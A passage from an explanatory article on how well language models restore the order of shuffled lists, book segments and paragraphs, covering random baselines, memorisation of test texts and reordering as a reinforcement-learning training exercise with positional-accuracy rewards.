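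Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also compared the model with chance. For each list length they generated 1,000 random orders and calculated what share of them the model outperformed. The model ranked at or above the 95th percentile on tau at every length. It dropped to the 50th percentile on perfect matches for lists of 20 or more events, because neither the model nor the random orders ever got a whole list right. At those lengths, a model with a tau of 0.87 had the same perfect match ratio as random guessing.

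The same random-order baseline would be useful for sentences. A program can generate random orders in a moment, and the baseline automatically accounts for the length of the text and any sentence the tester supplies in advance.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was asked to sort US presidents. The list left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who served non-consecutive terms, so it had at most 43 names. The model omitted at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, and in 64 it added presidents who were not in the prompt. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman excluded the missing names and most of the added ones before scoring, so tau covers only the remaining names.

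Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium and high effort sorted every list perfectly, including those with all 43 names. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got few long lists completely right, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at minimal effort.

These perfect scores are probably weak evidence of how well models can order the sentences of a paragraph. In one trial with 30 names, Claude first wrote out the presidents with their terms of office and then marked those that were not on the list. Once the model has the dates, the sorting is mechanical. The sentences of a paragraph usually have no dates or similar key to sort by. This may be why more reasoning eliminated GPT-5's frequent errors on presidents but raised the share of ROC stories that GPT-5-mini ordered correctly only from 68% to 76%.

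### Passages from a book

The second study, *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, September 2026), returned to running text. It introduced 22 tasks to test which become much harder as the input grows. One of them, Reorder, shuffles consecutive segments from a single Project Gutenberg book. The model has to list the segments in their original order, and its answer is scored by tau. One test item uses 50 segments from Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel *Flatland*.

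One way to classify the tasks is by how many small judgements a solution requires. Finding one fact in a collection of documents takes one judgement per document. Restoring an order requires checking pairs of segments, even for a program that can judge perfectly whether two segments are neighbours. Fifty segments form 1,225 pairs, and doubling the number of segments roughly quadruples the work. Real judgements contain mistakes, so the program must also find the best chain from imperfect scores, which is the much harder problem that the ordering systems of 2003 faced.

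Besides prompting models, Singhal and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 20,000 examples of each task, with inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On the 12 tasks whose difficulty grows at the same rate as the input length, the average score fell from 0.91 at the shortest length to 0.79 at the longest. On the ten tasks whose difficulty grows faster, including Reorder, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

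The paper lists Reorder as one of two tasks so difficult that scores approach zero. A Kendall's tau near zero is no better than guessing. Scores also approached zero with a method that needs less computation, in which the model reads each segment separately before combining them.

A model of this size is a poor guide to what the largest models can do, but the result shows that practice on thousands of examples is not enough for a small one. The highest possible score is also unclear, because a careful reader might be unable to place many single sentences from the middle of a novel. Singhal and colleagues chose the task to study how the difficulty grows, which does not require a perfect answer to be possible.

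### Test texts the models may have memorised

A model that has memorised a paragraph can put its shuffled sentences back in order without working out how they connect. This was a minor concern with the generators of 2017, which were trained on Wikipedia sentences that did not overlap with the test paragraphs. Large language models are trained on a large part of the public internet, including scientific abstracts, Wikipedia's film plots, recipe sites and out-of-copyright novels.

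Li and Carenini acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a commercial model's score reflects reasoning or memory, because its developer does not disclose the training data. To reduce the risk, they included some recent datasets in their benchmark. However, its seven ordering datasets all came out between 2016 and 2021, so ordering is among the parts most exposed to the problem. They also suggest that GPT-5-mini's good results on scientific abstracts may come from similar texts in its training data.

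The presidents experiment suggests that memory can raise an ordering score. GPT-4.1's tau was 0.93 for lists of 10 to 25 names but rose to 1.00 for all 43, although longer lists should be harder. The model has met the complete sequence many times, unlike a random selection from it. Memory also caused mistakes, because the model seems to have recited the familiar list instead of sorting the one in the prompt. With 40 names in the prompt, it added presidents who were not there in 85% of trials. With all 43 it did so in 95%, and the added names must have been Cleveland and Trump, since every other president was already on the list.

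The paragraph results show no sign that models reproduced whole texts from memory. A memorised text should be about as easy to restore when it is long as when it is short, yet no text longer than 17 sentences was restored perfectly. Partial memory is harder to rule out. A model may have partly memorised which sentence opens a well-known abstract, and that alone would raise tau.

A better test would compare a model's scores on paragraphs written after its training ended with its scores on older texts of the same kind and length. If the model did equally well on both, memory could not explain much. Scientific abstracts would suit this comparison because new ones appear every day, but Project Gutenberg novels would not. Singhal and colleagues kept their own training and test documents apart, but Qwen3.5-4B's earlier general training could have included the same books. Any memory of them was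 evidently not enough to restore the order, since the model scored so low.

### Reordering as a training exercise

Restoring order has also become a way to train language models. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) uses it to improve mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A program can easily check the final answer to a calculation but not the steps in between, and a proof may have no single final answer.

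One training method turns existing worked solutions into two kinds of exercise. In the first, a program hides formulas or steps and the model fills them in. In the second, the program shuffles the steps and the model restores their order. Neither requires human labeling. The model then trains on calculation problems, with a reward only for the correct final answer.

The reward for reordering is positional accuracy, the share of steps in exactly their original position. Wang and colleagues point out that an order with every step misplaced gets 0. With ten steps, a complete reversal gets 0, and so does an order in which only the first step has moved to the end, although its tau is 0.60. A random order of ten steps gets 0.1 on average, because each step has a one in ten chance of landing in its original position.

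This matters because the training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the four answers to a ten-step puzzle are the shifted order, a reversal, a random order with one step in the right place and a random order with two. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.075. The shifted order's reward is below the average, so training makes that order less likely and both random orders more likely. A reward equal to the share of correctly ordered pairs would give the shifted order 0.8 and a random order 0.5 on average.

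The harsh reward may do little damage, because many worked solutions are short and positional accuracy still favours the better answers among those that are already mostly correct. With this training, Wang and colleagues improved two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on four sets of competition problems. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by an average of 9.9% relative to ordinary training with final-answer rewards. That average does not separate the effect of reordering from that of filling in hidden steps, or show how a reward based on pairs would have compared.

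Mathematical steps, like sentences, can have more than one good order. Two lemmas that do not depend on each other can come in either order, but only the order in the reference solution earns the reward.

Training models on reordering exercises complicates the use of reordering as a test. Laban and colleagues' rule excludes models trained on shuffled text, but testers can apply it only if developers disclose how they trained their models. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a good score came from understanding the text or from practice at putting steps in order.
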